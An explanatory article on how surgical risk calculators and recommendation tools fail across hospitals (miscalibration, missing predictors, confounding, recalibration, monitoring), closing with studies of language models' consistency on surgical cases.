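The calculator ranked patients well by risk of death, and the total number of deaths it predicted was almost exactly right. With only 25 deaths, though, the true ratio of observed to predicted deaths could be a third lower or 50% higher. The rankings for pneumonia and cardiac complications were still useful, but the predicted risks were less than a third of the observed rates. For surgical site infection, both the ranking and the predicted risks were poor. The confidence interval for the infection AUROC runs from 0.462 to 0.626, so the ranking may have been no better than guessing.

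The patients and the calculator are the same in each case, so whether a model suits a patient depends on the outcome being predicted as well as on the patient. A surgeon who has seen accurate mortality predictions can't assume that the calculator's infection predictions are also accurate.

The study covered one hospital and was not designed to separate the possible causes of the gaps, but some causes fit the figures better than others.

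### How typical these results are

Large errors are common in other tests of the calculator. *Preoperative risk prediction tools that predict morbidity risk in adults undergoing surgery*, by Wale, Ayres and colleagues, reviews 118 studies of 12 tools used in Wales, including 40 studies of the NSQIP calculator. Across 21 studies of the calculator, the median ratio of observed to expected complications was 1.55, with a range from 0.74 to 11.8. The median AUROC was 0.60. None of the 12 tools predicted complications adequately in every specialty. The review covers only non-emergency surgery, and its results give all studies equal weight because the reviewers did not assess their quality.

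*A meta-analysis of the American college of surgeons risk calculator's predictive accuracy* (Goodwin, Kurapaty and colleagues, 2024) pooled 53 studies with 30,134 patients. The calculator significantly underestimated complications and deaths in five of ten specialties, by between 2.7 percentage points in spinal surgery and 9.8 in gynaecology. In colorectal surgery the gap was 0.6 points. That average came from only three studies, and overestimates and underestimates could have cancelled out, but it gives no reason to think the calculator generally fails for colorectal patients. The Istanbul figures probably reflect something about emergencies, or about this hospital and its records.

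### A different mix of patients

A change in P(X) alone does not make a model's estimates wrong if the model has learned the right risk for every kind of patient. Errors are more likely for kinds of patient that were rare in its training data. Suppose a model learned from patients aged 50 to 80, whose risk of complications rose steadily from 5% to 11%, and it extends that line to give a 90-year-old a risk of 13% when the true risk is 22%. In a hospital where two in every 100 patients are that old, there would be about 0.2 more complications per 100 operations than the model predicts. In a hospital where 30 in every 100 are that old, there would be 2.7 more. The estimate for each 90-year-old is nine points too low in both hospitals, but only the second is likely to notice.

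The registers behind surgical models contain only people whom surgeons chose to operate on, and they hold few examples of some operations. Gynaecological cancer procedures made up 5.3% of the NSQIP cases in a study by Rivard and colleagues, as summarised by Goodwin and colleagues. Hospitals can also choose which specialties they submit data for, and Goodwin and colleagues suspect that this leaves the NSQIP calculator with little data in the fields where it predicts badly.

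Patient mix also changes the AUROC, even when every estimate is correct. Ranking a hernia repair against a liver resection by risk is easier than ranking two liver resections. This may partly explain why, in the review by Wale and colleagues, the calculator's median AUROC was 0.92 in studies that mixed kinds of surgery and 0.50 in orthopaedic studies. However, there were only three mixed studies, and one of them found 0.55.

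The severity of the Istanbul patients' illness probably does not explain the calculator's errors by itself. More than half of the patients (57%) depended on others for some or all daily activities, and in 28% the cancer had spread, but the calculator has inputs for both. Ergin and colleagues also cite an analysis of ACS's own data in which the calculator performed well for emergencies and for patients with high ASA classes. In Istanbul it predicted about the right number of deaths, which one would expect it to get wrong if the patients had simply been too ill for the model.

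### The same patient data, a different risk

P(Y | X) changes when two patients with identical data are treated differently. The clearest case in Istanbul is discharge to a nursing or rehabilitation facility. The calculator predicted 55.7 such discharges, and four occurred. Where a patient goes after surgery depends on whether such facilities exist nearby and who pays for them, so the gap probably has little to do with how well the patients recovered. Ergin and colleagues advise readers to take availability and payment into account when interpreting the figure.

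The same thing happens within the United States. *Do Publicly Available Risk Calculators Apply to Adult Spinal Deformity Surgery?* (Pajak, Samuel and colleagues, 2025) tested the calculator on 198 patients of a single surgeon in New York. The calculator predicted that 41.6% would be discharged somewhere other than home, but 10.2% were. Length of stay depends just as much on local custom. *Predictive value of the American college of surgeons "surgical risk calculator"* (Bucher, Tamulevicius and colleagues, 2025) found that patients having breast or body-contouring surgery at a hospital in Hannover stayed for seven days, while the calculator predicted 1.4.

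Errors of this kind matter for planning beds but have little bearing on whether to operate. Differences in care that affect harm do bear on that decision. Suppose that equally ill patients really do get more wound infections at the Istanbul hospital than at NSQIP hospitals. The calculator's 12.8% average would then be a fair description of the risk at NSQIP hospitals, but not at the Istanbul hospital. Similarly, the 14% given to the man with colon cancer describes patients like him at the hospitals that contributed to the register. If his own hospital does better or worse, nothing he or his surgeon can enter into the calculator will adjust for that.

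### A feature the model does not use

Sometimes the care is the same and the relation between data and outcome still changes, because the model lacks an important fact about the patients. Call the missing fact U. The risk that the model learns for a given X is then an average over patients with and without it:

P(Y | X) = P(Y | X, U) × P(U | X) + P(Y | X, not U) × P(not U | X)

Suppose U is earlier radiotherapy to the abdomen, and men with the same X have a 30% risk of a serious complication if they had it and a 12% risk if they didn't. In the training data, 5% of them had radiotherapy, so the model learns a risk of 0.05 × 30% + 0.95 × 12%, or 12.9%. At a cancer centre where 40% of them had it, the average risk is 19.2%. The centre's surgeons therefore see more complications than the model predicts, even though each kind of patient has the same risk there as elsewhere. At both hospitals,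 12.9% is too low for the irradiated men, whose risk is 30%.

In Istanbul, one candidate for U is wound contamination. Surgeons recorded contaminated or dirty wounds in 97 of the 198 patients, but the calculator has no input for this. Such an input would be hard to include because a surgeon often learns how much the bowel has spilled only after opening the abdomen. Ergin and colleagues suggest contamination as a possible contributor, but they did not test this, for example by comparing infection rates between the clean and contaminated cases.

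A missing predictor is also the leading explanation for the calculator's large underestimate of risk in abdominoplasty, the removal of loose skin and fat from the belly. Schulz, Kirsten and colleagues (2024), in *Hope for the best, but prepare for the worst*, studied 205 patients in Leipzig who had this operation after losing at least half of their excess weight. The calculator predicted complications in 8.6% of them, but 26.3% had one. It predicted that 1.6% would return to the operating theatre, but 18.8% did.

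The calculator uses current body mass index (BMI). These patients' average BMI had fallen from 50.0 to 30.7, so that input did not distinguish them from people whose BMI had always been around 30.7. Other research links earlier weight-loss surgery to poor nutrition and more complications, and Schulz and colleagues recommend that ACS add a question about previous weight-loss surgery.

The missing question probably explains only part of the gap. Schulz and colleagues cite earlier work that found a 60 to 87% higher risk after weight-loss surgery. Raising 8.6% by that much gives 14 to 16%, well short of 26.3%. Surgical technique, the amount of tissue removed and how the hospital recorded complications could all account for some of the rest. The hospital also operated on 86 people who had not lost as much weight, but the study excluded them. If the calculator had proved accurate for them, the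 evidence that the missing question contributed to the gap would be much stronger.

### One code for a complicated operation

The calculator identifies the operation by a single billing code, which can leave out part of a surgery for spinal deformity. The New York patients had an average of nine levels of the spine fused, and in 26% the surgeon also cut through a whole vertebra to straighten the back. A long fusion and cutting the vertebra have separate codes, but a user can enter only one. Pajak and colleagues think this is why the calculator ranked patients' risk poorly, with an AUROC of 0.57 for any complication.

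Their data partly support this. Operations on patients who had complications lasted 305 minutes on average, against 255 for the others, and involved more blood loss, so the size of the operation did seem to matter. But if the code didn't reflect how big these operations were, the calculator should have predicted too few complications, and instead it predicted a rate of 15.2% when the actual rate was 9.1%. One practised surgeon at a specialist hospital may have had better results than average, which would hide the code's effect on the overall rate.

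Pajak and colleagues nevertheless describe the calibration as strong, because the Brier score for any complication was 0.09. A model that gave every patient a risk of 9.1% would have scored slightly better, at 0.083.

Head and neck surgery provides a cleaner comparison. In a study described by Goodwin and colleagues, Vosler and colleagues looked separately at operations with and without a free flap, a piece of tissue moved with its blood vessels from elsewhere in the body to rebuild the area. The calculator predicted every outcome accurately for patients without a flap, but only eight of 12 for patients with one. Because both groups came from the same study, differences in how hospitals keep records are less likely to explain the gap.

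The Istanbul team used the codes for the operations that patients actually had. But a surgeon who consults the calculator before an emergency operation has to guess whether she will be able to join the bowel ends or will have to bring one out through the skin as a stoma, and the predicted risks depend on that guess.

### What counts as a complication

A model can also appear wrong because two hospitals count different things as complications. In New York, Pajak and colleagues also tried SpineSage, a calculator made for spinal surgery. Of the 198 patients, 18 had a complication by the ACS definition, while 135 of the same 198 had one by SpineSage's definition, mainly because it includes blood transfusion, which is routine in operations of this size.

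The Istanbul figures may have the same problem. ACS counts only cardiac arrest and heart attack as cardiac complications, while Ergin and colleagues counted any complication the treating doctors had diagnosed as cardiac. For this difference to explain the whole gap, about 20 of the 28 recorded cardiac complications would have to be something else, such as a disturbed heart rhythm, which is quite possible. For definitions to explain the whole gap in surgical site infections, about 55 of the 80 recorded infections would have to fail the ACS criteria. Some may well fail them, but two thirds seems a lot, so part of the excess is probably real.

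Doctors can't disagree in this way about whether a patient died, and the observed and predicted totals for deaths matched. This fits the idea that definitions explain some of the gaps for other outcomes. The evidence is weak, though, because the totals for ileus also matched, and doctors can easily disagree about when a slow bowel becomes an ileus. Rereading the 80 patients' notes and applying the ACS criteria could settle the question.

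Differences in recording also affect X. The calculator's default answer for unknown conditions is "No", which makes patients look healthier at hospitals whose staff leave more fields blank. National registers can have the same weakness. *Performance Drift in Machine Learning Models for Cardiac Surgery Risk Prediction*, by Dong, Sinha and colleagues, used UK heart surgery data and followed the register's rule of generally treating a missing risk factor as absent.

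### Change over time

Dong and colleagues used those data to find out how quickly a model goes out of date. They trained five kinds of machine-learning model on 157,196 operations from 2012 to 2016 and tested them, along with EuroSCORE II, on 69,891 operations from 2017 to March 2019. A single score combining discrimination, calibration and clinical usefulness fell for all six models.

The decline was modest. On the fitted trend, the best overall model's AUROC fell by about 0.02 from 0.84 over the 27 months, and the neural network's fell by about 0.04. Logistic regression's calibration barely changed. The more useful finding may be that the change was uneven. Performance dropped at the end of 2017 and again in the middle of 2018, when the proportions of planned, urgent and emergency operations also shifted sharply. A hospital that checks its model once a year could miss a few months of worse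 performance.

Procedure codes change too. Bucher and colleagues point out that the American Medical Association revises them every year, and that a recent release contained 420 updates. An outdated model is a less likely explanation for the Istanbul results, because ACS had last updated the calculator's parameters in April 2026, after all the operations had taken place.

### An infection model in three hospitals

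Most of these studies test a finished calculator, which leaves the reasons for its failures to speculation. A Dutch and Belgian project also rebuilt the model at each new hospital. Van der Meijden, van Boekel and colleagues (2024), in *Development and validation of artificial intelligence models for early detection*, developed PERISCOPE, which uses 56 inputs from the electronic record to predict infection within seven or 30 days of surgery. It gives its estimate within an hour of the operation ending. The team trained it at Leiden's university hospital and then tested it in Nijmegen and Genk, using operations from 2022 and 2023. The whole dataset covered 253,010 procedures.

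At Leiden the AUROC for infection within 30 days was 0.82. *Before Sepsis Strikes*, a systematic review of such models, reports AUROCs of about 0.77 and 0.85 at the other two hospitals. These rose to about 0.82 and 0.91 after the team retrained the model on each hospital's own earlier patients. An earlier version was less accurate when the team tried it at another hospital, according to the Surgical Infection Society's *AI Tool Predicts Surgical Infections, but Is Highly Site Specific*, a report from a 2022 meeting.

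The Leiden model had a higher AUROC in Genk than in Leiden even before retraining, so moving a model does not always reduce its AUROC. Genk's patients may have been easier to rank. The improvement after retraining is more informative because it means the model ranked patients differently, which suggests that the link between the recorded data and recorded infection differed between the hospitals.

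It is harder to tell whether the difference lay in the patients or in the records. The researchers had too many patients to check each chart, so they also counted a patient as infected if doctors gave antibiotics for more than 72 hours, other than as prevention. A hospital where surgeons prescribe five days of antibiotics on suspicion will therefore have more patients counted as infected than one where they stop after two. A retrained model learns these prescribing habits along with the biology. Some of the team are affiliated with a company, Healthplus.ai. The software that builds the models is proprietary, which makes it difficult for others to repeat the work.

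*AI-based Postoperative Infection Prediction*, by van der Meijden, van Boekel and colleagues, cites the poor performance of a sepsis model that many hospitals had already adopted as one reason for testing PERISCOPE so widely. The best-known case of this kind is the Epic sepsis model, which came with a record system used across the United States. In 2021 Wong and colleagues tested it on patients at the University of Michigan's hospital and found an AUROC of 0.63, well below the 0.76 to 0.83 that Epic had reported. At the alert threshold they examined, it missed about two thirds of the patients who developed sepsis. Epic has since revised the model and advised hospitals to train it on their own patients. The 2021 results show what can happen when hospitals install a model before testing it locally, but they do not measure the later version's performance.

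### Recalibrating a model for one hospital

Retraining takes a great deal of data. Van der Meijden and colleagues set a minimum of 10,000 procedures for it, whereas the Istanbul hospital had 198 usable cases in five years. Recalibration needs fewer patients because it keeps the original model and adjusts only its output. If p is the model's estimate and p′ the corrected one, the usual formula is:

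log(p′ / (1 − p′)) = a + b × log(p / (1 − p))

The odds are p / (1 − p), so a risk of 20% is odds of 0.25. The intercept a moves every estimate up or down, and the slope b spreads the estimates out or brings them closer together. When a = 0 and b = 1, the estimates stay the same.

In Istanbul, the average predicted risk of surgical site infection was 12.8% (odds of 0.147), but the observed rate was 40.4% (odds of 0.678). If the slope b stays at 1, the correction has to multiply the odds by about 4.6, so the intercept a is roughly 1.5. This would bring the hospital's average prediction close to the observed rate. It would also raise an individual estimate of 5% to 20%, and one of 25% to 61%.

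The two patients would still be badly served, because a calculator with an AUROC of 0.544 can hardly tell who will get an infection and so gives little reason to put one patient at three times the risk of the other. A smaller slope would bring the estimates closer together. With b = 0.2, an invented value, they would become about 36% and 44%, which better reflects how little the calculator can distinguish. Ergin and colleagues did not recalibrate the model, and they warn that correcting the average would not fix the weak ranking. They also say that anyone who does recalibrate should check the result on separate patients. If many of the 80 infections were minor ones that ACS would not count, a recalibrated estimate would include the risk of those infections, and patients might decline surgery for fear of something that needs only a dressing.

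Recalibration helps even less when a patient has a rare feature that the model does not use. In an invented hospital, the model gives 1,000 patients a risk of 5% each. The true risk is 9% for 950 of them and 29% for the other 50, who have the feature, so 100 complications occur instead of the predicted 50. Setting a to 0.75 and leaving b at 1 raises every estimate to 10%, including those for the 50 patients with the feature.

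| Patients | True risk | Estimate before | O/E before | Estimate after | O/E after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 950 | 9% | 5% | 1.8 | 10% | 0.9 |
| 50 | 29% | 5% | 5.8 | 10% | 2.9 |
| All 1,000 | 10% | 5% | 2.0 | 10% | 1.0 |

The hospital's O/E is now perfect, but the 50 patients still have almost three times the risk their surgeon tells them. If the threshold for closer monitoring is 15%, none of them receives it before or after the correction. No choice of a and b could help them, because the formula produces the same corrected risk for everyone with the same original estimate.

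Lowering a calculator's estimates to match a surgeon's average can make them less accurate for some patients. The New York surgeon's patients had fewer complications than predicted, and recalibrating to his average would lower an estimate of 17% to 10%. But Pajak and colleagues report that in another group of spinal deformity patients, studied by Naessig and colleagues, the calculator predicted complications in 17% of frail patients and 71% had one. The two hospitals may differ in many ways, so nobody knows whether frail patients in New York fared as badly. If they did, the correction would have made their estimates less accurate while making the hospital's average estimate more accurate.

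### Monitoring after installation

Dong and colleagues urge hospitals to keep monitoring their models, since a model that fits today may not next year. The simplest way is to add up predicted and observed complications every month and look for a growing gap. If a hospital does 200 operations a year with an average predicted risk of 10%, it expects 20 complications. If 30 occur, the ratio of observed to expected complications is 1.5, with a 95% confidence interval from about 1.0 to 2.1, so after one year the staff have fair grounds to suspect a problem.

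Errors that affect a small group take much longer to detect. If 5% of those patients belong to the misjudged minority in the table above, the hospital sees ten of them in a year. The model predicts one complication among them and about three occur. The confidence interval runs from 0.6 to 8.8, so the model could even be overestimating their risk. Even a hospital that records the feature these patients share would need several years of data to be reasonably sure that the model underestimates it. Hospitals could get an answer sooner by pooling their data, provided they define the feature and the complication in the same way.

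Using a model also changes the data that staff would use to check it. Leiden's hospital planned to make PERISCOPE a standard tool, according to Universiteit Leiden's *AI model predicts risk of infection in postoperative patients* (2025). If doctors respond to a high estimate with measures that prevent an infection, the model will appear to have overestimated the risk. If they respond by watching the patient more closely, they may find mild infections that would otherwise go unrecorded, and the estimate will appear accurate or even too low. An analyst who recalibrates the model on data that reflect prevented infections will lower the estimates for the patients whom the extra care protected. To avoid this, the hospital has to record what staff did in response to each estimate as well as what happened to the patient.

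## How a wrong estimate becomes a wrong treatment recommendation

An error in a risk estimate harms a patient mainly by changing a decision about their care. Some tools leave that decision to the surgeon, while others recommend a treatment. Either way, a sound recommendation requires the patient's risk under each option, the treatment effect (the difference made by choosing one option over the other), and a judgment of how much each outcome matters.

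### From risk to recommendation

Suppose a tool estimates that a patient's risk of dying within a year is 10% with surgery and 25% without it. Counting deaths alone, the tool recommends surgery because it appears to lower her risk by 15 percentage points. But the patient is frail, and the tool has no input for frailty. If her risk is actually 35% with surgery and still 25% without it, surgery raises her risk by 10 points, and the tool should recommend against it. Among 100 patients like her, following the tool would lead to 35 deaths instead of 25.

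Frailty often makes the untreated illness more dangerous too, which can reverse the recommendation again:

| | Death with surgery | Death without surgery | Effect of surgery | Fewer deaths with |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The tool's estimates | 10% | 25% | −15 points | Surgery |
| Frailty raises only the surgical risk | 35% | 25% | +10 points | No surgery |
| Frailty raises both risks | 35% | 45% | −10 points | Surgery |

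In the last row, the tool's estimate of surgical risk is 25 points too low, but its recommendation is still right. A surgeon therefore can't decide against operating just because the surgical risk is high. *Calibrated Reliance on Large Language Models for Personalized Surgical Care* (Barone, Selvaggi and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a frail patient with kidney disease and a newly diagnosed cancer of the digestive tract. Surgery may be dangerous for this patient but still offer a real benefit, because the outlook without it is poor. Equally, a low surgical risk does not make an operation worthwhile.

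In this example, the algorithm recommends surgery if the estimated risk of death with surgery is lower than the risk without it, which is also an estimate. If the risk without surgery is 25%, the surgical estimate of 10% could be almost 15 points too low without changing the recommendation, but if it is 12%, an estimate three points too low would change it.

Deaths are also rarely the only outcome that matters. Suppose the tool's mortality figures are right, but surgery leaves 30% of patients alive and permanently dependent on nursing care, compared with 5% without surgery. Let w be how bad the patient considers that life, on a scale where 0 is no loss and 1 is as bad as death. Her expected losses are:

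Surgery: 0.10 + 0.30w

No surgery: 0.25 + 0.05w

The two are equal when w = 0.6. A patient who puts w at 0.3 should prefer surgery, and one who puts it at 0.8 should decline, even though their risks are identical. A tool that ranks the options by survival in effect sets w to 0 for everyone. In *Artificial Intelligence and Large Language Models in Surgical Shared Decision-Making*, Koliou, Kourtidis and colleagues (2026) warn against hiding value judgements in such rankings and against guessing a patient's values from demographic data.

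### Why surgical records mislead about treatment

The tool's 10% and 25% could both accurately reflect a hospital's records. For example, a hospital might consider 2,400 patients for surgery, all with the same recorded data. Half are frail, which the surgeons notice at the bedside but nobody writes down. The surgeons operate on most of the robust patients and turn down most of the frail ones.

| | Robust | Frail | All |
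|---|---|---|---|
| Had surgery | 1,000 (50 died) | 200 (70 died) | 1,200 (120 died, 10%) |
| Did not have surgery | 200 (50 died) | 1,000 (250 died) | 1,200 (300 died, 25%) |

An analyst who compared the totals would conclude that surgery prevented 15 deaths per 100 patients, but much of that difference arose because the surgeons chose fitter patients. At the death rates in the table, 480 of the 2,400 patients (20%) would have died if everyone had received surgery and 600 (25%) if nobody had, so the average benefit is five percentage points. That average combines a 20-point benefit for robust patients with a 10-point harm for frail ones.

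The surgeons' own choices led to 420 deaths. A tool that learned from these records would recommend surgery for all 2,400 patients. Following its recommendations would raise the number of deaths to 480 because they would replace decisions that used information missing from the records. If the hospital had recorded frailty, a tool could have recommended surgery only for the robust patients, and 360 patients would have died.

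Frailty is a confounder here because it affects both which treatment patients get and how they fare. A confounder is worse than the missing predictors that make a risk calculator inaccurate, because it can make a harmful treatment look beneficial.

A register of operations also leaves out the 1,200 patients whom the surgeons turned down, so its 10% risk applies only to patients a surgeon had already accepted. A surgeon who consults a calculator while still deciding needs the risk for everyone she might operate on, which averages 20% in this example.

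### When good care makes a dangerous condition look safe

The treatment patients received can distort a model's risk estimates even when nobody is using the model to compare treatments. In the 1990s, researchers trained several models to predict which patients with pneumonia would die, so that hospitals could treat low-risk patients at home. One model, a readable set of rules, included the rule that asthma lowered the risk of death. *Intelligible Models for HealthCare* (Caruana et al., 2015) explains that hospitals usually sent patients with asthma straight to intensive care, where the care was so effective that they died less often than other patients with pneumonia.

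The rule correctly described what happened under the usual care. But a hospital that used it to send patients with asthma home would have removed the care that kept them alive. Testing the model on more patients from the same hospitals could not have exposed the problem, because those patients would have had the same intensive care. The 1990s team chose not to use its most accurate model, a neural network, because it might have learned similar patterns that nobody could see. Caruana and colleagues later found the asthma pattern in the same data with a model that shows each factor's contribution, so a doctor can notice the pattern and remove it.

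A surgical model could easily mistake the benefit of intensive care for a low underlying risk. Suppose a hospital sends every patient with severe sleep apnoea to intensive care after an operation, and 2% of them have a breathing crisis there. On an ordinary ward, 8% of them would have one. Patients without sleep apnoea go to the ward, where 4% have a crisis. A model trained on these records would predict half the risk for patients with sleep apnoea. If the hospital then used the model to allocate intensive-care beds, these patients would be the first to lose theirs.

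### Overlap between treated and untreated patients

To learn how surgery affects a certain kind of patient, an analyst needs data on patients of that kind who had surgery and others who did not, a condition called overlap. The example of 2,400 patients had overlap because some robust and some frail patients received each treatment. If the surgeons had turned down every frail patient, the analyst could not have learned that frail patients had a 35% surgical risk, even with perfect records of frailty. A model would still produce an estimate for a frail patient, but by extrapolating from robust patients, whose surgical risk was 5%.

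More records don't help if they all show the same choice. Overlap is often poorest where guidelines are clearest, because nearly everyone with a given condition gets the recommended treatment. It is best where surgeons disagree, so the wide variation in their decisions to operate produces data from which a tool could learn something about treatment, even though it also makes bad recommendations hard to spot.

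Analysts use the propensity score, the chance that a patient with particular data receives a given treatment in current practice, to check overlap. A high AUROC is desirable in a risk model, but in a model of who gets treated, an AUROC of 1 means that the data perfectly separate treated from untreated patients, so there may be no similar patients to compare across the two groups.

### A framework for learning recommendations from records

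Gutman, Sheiba and colleagues (2025), in *From Observational Data to Clinical Recommendations*, combine these requirements into a procedure for building a recommendation tool. They tried it on a decision about drugs for hospital patients with heart failure whose kidneys had begun to fail. Diuretics, which clear excess fluid, relieve the heart but can strain the kidneys, and no clear guideline tells doctors whether to reduce the dose. The procedure has 11 steps:

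1. **Define the decision.** Clinicians and analysts choose one decision at a fixed moment, with few options and an outcome that matters. Here the options were to reduce the dose, or to maintain or increase it. The outcome was how far creatinine, a blood marker of kidney function, returned towards its level on admission.
2. **Look for confounders.** The team lists everything that affects both the choice and the outcome, and checks that the records contain it or a reasonable substitute. It leaves out anything that happened after the decision.
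3. **Estimate propensity scores.** A model learns how likely each patient was to receive each option.
4. **Check overlap.** The team sets upper and lower limits for the score. It asks clinicians whether patients outside them really do have only one usual treatment.
5. **Run a simulation.** The team keeps the real patients and treatments but invents the outcomes, so that it knows the right answer and can see whether its methods find it.
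6. **Estimate treatment effects.** A simple method trains one outcome model on patients who had the treatment and another on those who did not, then subtracts one prediction from the other for each patient.
7. **Check the effects.** Several methods should give similar answers, and the average effect should be close to what earlier studies found, unless the patients differ.
8. **Decide when to defer.** The team picks a rule for withholding recommendations.
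9. **See who gets no recommendation.** Vulnerable groups may be over-represented.
10. **Write the treatment policy.** This is a rule that assigns each patient a treatment or a deferral. The team estimates the average outcome if a hospital followed it, using patients whose data played no part in building it.
11. **Compare it with simple alternatives.** These include what the doctors did, random choice and giving everyone the same treatment.

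The deferral rule uses two quantities. One is e(x), the propensity score of a patient with data x. The other is τ(x), the estimated treatment effect for patients with those data:

τ(x) = average outcome with treatment − average outcome without it

The team calculates a range for τ(x) that allows for limited data and some hidden confounding. The tool withholds its recommendation if e(x) is outside the chosen limits or if the range for τ(x) includes zero. For example, if the range for the change in a patient's risk of death with surgery is −25 to −5 percentage points, the tool recommends surgery. If the range is −25 to +5 percentage points, surgery might do harm, so the tool makes no recommendation and the clinician decides.

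In the heart failure study, the limits for e(x) were 0.21 and 0.90, and 461 of the 530 hospital stays used for testing fell between them. (Gutman and colleagues give the number remaining at this point as 481.) The uncertainty rule led to 139 more deferrals, about 30% of the remaining cases, even though it was lenient. It made no allowance for limited data and assumed that hidden confounders could change the odds of a patient's treatment by a factor of only about 1.1.

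This allowance of 1.1 would not have protected the frail patients in the surgical example, because the tool would still have recommended surgery for everybody. The odds of having surgery were even overall, but five to one for robust patients and one to five for frail ones, so the unrecorded confounder changed the odds by a factor of five. No test on the data can show that an allowance is large enough, so the framework relies heavily on asking clinicians how they choose.

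### Results of the heart failure study

Under the doctors' choices, creatinine returned 22.1% of the way to its admission level on average. Gutman and colleagues estimate that their best policy, which used ridge regression, would have raised this to 45.8%. The policy did better than the doctors' choices in 9,972 of 10,000 resamplings of the test data. But reducing the dose for everybody would have achieved 37.6%, which was not significantly different statistically from the best policy's result. The study therefore gives little evidence that tailoring the dose to each patient would have helped the kidneys more than reducing it for everybody.

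The heart results give more reason to tailor treatment. Reducing everyone's dose was estimated to lead to more 30-day readmissions for heart failure than the doctors' choices, and the ridge policy was about as bad. A policy built with XGBoost did better than the doctors on both outcomes. Choosing between these policies means weighing harm to the kidneys against harm to the heart, and Gutman and colleagues acknowledge that their framework does not settle how to do that.

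The choice of method also mattered, as one of the six individual methods produced a policy that did slightly worse than the doctors, at 20.2%. All of these figures come from the version that defers only for lack of overlap. Because nobody has followed the policies in practice, the estimated benefits depend on the same untestable assumption as the recommendations, that the records contain every important confounder. Gutman and colleagues say that the real test would be a clinical trial.

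### Types of error

A wrong recommendation can come from any part of this process. The examples below are invented.

| Error | Surgical example | Consequence |
|---|---|---|
| Risk underestimated | A tool without an input for frailty gives a 10% risk of death when it is 35% | The patient has an operation that is more dangerous than going without |
| Risk overestimated | A tool counts a heart problem that resolved years ago as current | The surgeon turns down a patient whose cancer she could have removed |
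| Wrong treatment effect | Surgeons operated mainly on fitter patients, and a tool attributes their survival to surgery | The tool recommends surgery to people it harms |
| Wrong target | A hospital gives prehabilitation places to patients with the highest predicted costs | Equally ill patients who use less care miss out |
| Priorities ignored | A tool ranks bowel operations by survival for a woman who most wants to avoid a permanent stoma | She gets a slightly better chance of survival and the result she feared |
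| No supporting data | A tool recommends surgery for a rare condition that surgeons have always operated on | The comparison with not operating is a guess, but it looks like any other result |

These errors need different remedies. Better calibration would help with the first two, but it would not help the woman who wants to avoid a stoma, because her risk estimates may already be accurate.

A wrong target can also go unnoticed when the model predicts it well. *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm used to manage the health of populations* (Obermeyer et al., 2019) describes a well-known example from outside surgery, a tool that US health systems used to choose patients for extra support. The tool predicted future costs as a stand-in for need. The health systems spent less on Black patients than on equally ill white patients, so Black patients had to be sicker to get the same score. Selecting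 patients by illness would have raised the share of Black patients chosen from 17.7% to 46.5%. A surgical tool trained to predict length of stay or cost could go wrong in the same way.

*How Well Does ChatGPT-4o Reason?* reports that in hand surgery, the language model often failed to consider a patient's occupation, dominant hand or goals, even when its advice agreed with guidelines. The best treatment for a broken wrist bone may be different for a violinist and a retired teacher. ChatGPT-4o is now an old model, but a newer one would have the same problem whenever its input left out what the patient wants.

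### Operations that never happened

When a surgeon performs a harmful operation, the hospital may find out. Staff record the complication in the notes and in a register, and colleagues may discuss it at a meeting. Nobody can be sure that a particular patient who died would have lived without surgery, but an unusually high death rate is visible.

Wrongly withholding an operation leaves much less evidence of the error than wrongly performing one. Suppose a tool overestimates surgical risk, and surgeons therefore turn down 100 patients who had a 10% risk of death with surgery and a 25% risk without it. About 25 of them die instead of about 10. All 25 deaths look like the natural result of the disease, and nobody can tell which 15 patients surgery would have saved. Some may die at home or in another hospital, so the surgeons who turned them down may not learn of their deaths.

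Checking the tool would not reveal the error either. Its ratio of observed to expected deaths includes only patients who had surgery, so it leaves out these 100. If surgeons keep following the tool, they stop operating on such patients, and the hospital gathers no new data that could correct the estimate. Underestimated risks can be detected because those patients have surgery and their outcomes are recorded.

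Surgeons can withhold beneficial operations even when no algorithm is involved. *Personalized decision-making for acute cholecystitis* (Filiberto, Efron and colleagues, 2022) surveyed 50 surgeons and trainees at one hospital about a written case of severe gallbladder inflammation, with the options of removing the gallbladder or draining it through the skin. The respondents expected similar complication rates from both but better recovery after removal. For example, 62% thought the patient had less than an even chance of recovering after drainage, while 38% thought so for removal. Yet only 32% were likely to recommend removal.

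The only factor associated with the surgeons' recommendations was their estimate of the risk of complications from removal. Filiberto and colleagues suspect that the surgeons decided against removal to avoid its complications, even though the surgeons believed it was better for the patient. The survey was small and described a single invented patient, so it can't show how often surgeons do this in practice. But it suggests that a tool that shows only the risks of surgery could reinforce an existing tendency to consider one side of the decision.

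A randomised trial can expose this kind of error because it gives some patients the operation that surgeons would otherwise have withheld. Filiberto and colleagues cite a trial of 142 high-risk patients in which removing the gallbladder led to fewer major complications than drainage. Without a trial, hospitals could record everyone they considered for surgery, including those they turned down, and follow up both groups. They could then compare similar patients whose surgeons made different choices, although confounders could still bias the comparison.

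### Language models on surgical cases

A language model can recommend an operation without giving a risk, a treatment effect or any weighing of outcomes. Researchers therefore tend to compare its recommendation with that of a multidisciplinary team, the specialists who discuss a patient's case together.

Models' recommendations often agree moderately with clinicians' decisions. Yanagita, Saito and colleagues (2026), in *Not Whether to Operate but How Far?*, asked seven open-source models how extensive surgery for colorectal cancer should be. Even under the best conditions, the answer differed from the surgeons' decision for about a quarter of patients. *Large Language Models as Decision Support in Breast Cancer Management* found that GPT-5.5's recommendations agreed with a breast cancer team's more on treatments that follow from guidelines and tumour biology than on planning surgery for individual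 patients.

Disagreement with the clinical team does not prove that the model was wrong, because teams make mistakes and often have information the model lacks. *Inter-Model Variability of ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude in Treatment Recommendations* compared models on brain aneurysms (weak, bulging arteries) using case descriptions that left out other illnesses and blood-thinning drugs, which the team would have known about. A model can also give different answers to the same case. Yanagita and colleagues ran one model twice with identical settings, and its answers differed in 20 of 109 cases. In each of those 20 cases, at least one of the two answers must have disagreed with the surgeons.

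A better test is to change the case description and see whether the recommendation changes when it should. In *The Influence of Patient Persona and Affective Framing on Management Recommendations*, Narayan, Mariajoseph and colleagues (2026) kept the clinical facts the same and changed only who was speaking and how they felt. They used the cases of 67 patients with aneurysms that had not burst. Treatment can prevent a fatal bleed but can also cause a stroke. The specialist team had recommended it for 18 of the patients.

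The researchers wrote each case as a clinician's summary, as a neutral account by the patient, and as two more accounts in which the patient was anxious, in one about having treatment and in the other about going without it. They gave every version five times to ChatGPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6, and took each model's majority answer. Most recommendations stayed the same. But when the neutral account replaced the clinician's summary, Gemini stopped recommending treatment in seven cases. In another seven, ChatGPT switched from clipping, which requires opening the skull, to coiling, which a doctor does through a blood vessel. The patient expressed no preference in the neutral accounts, so there was no good reason for these changes.

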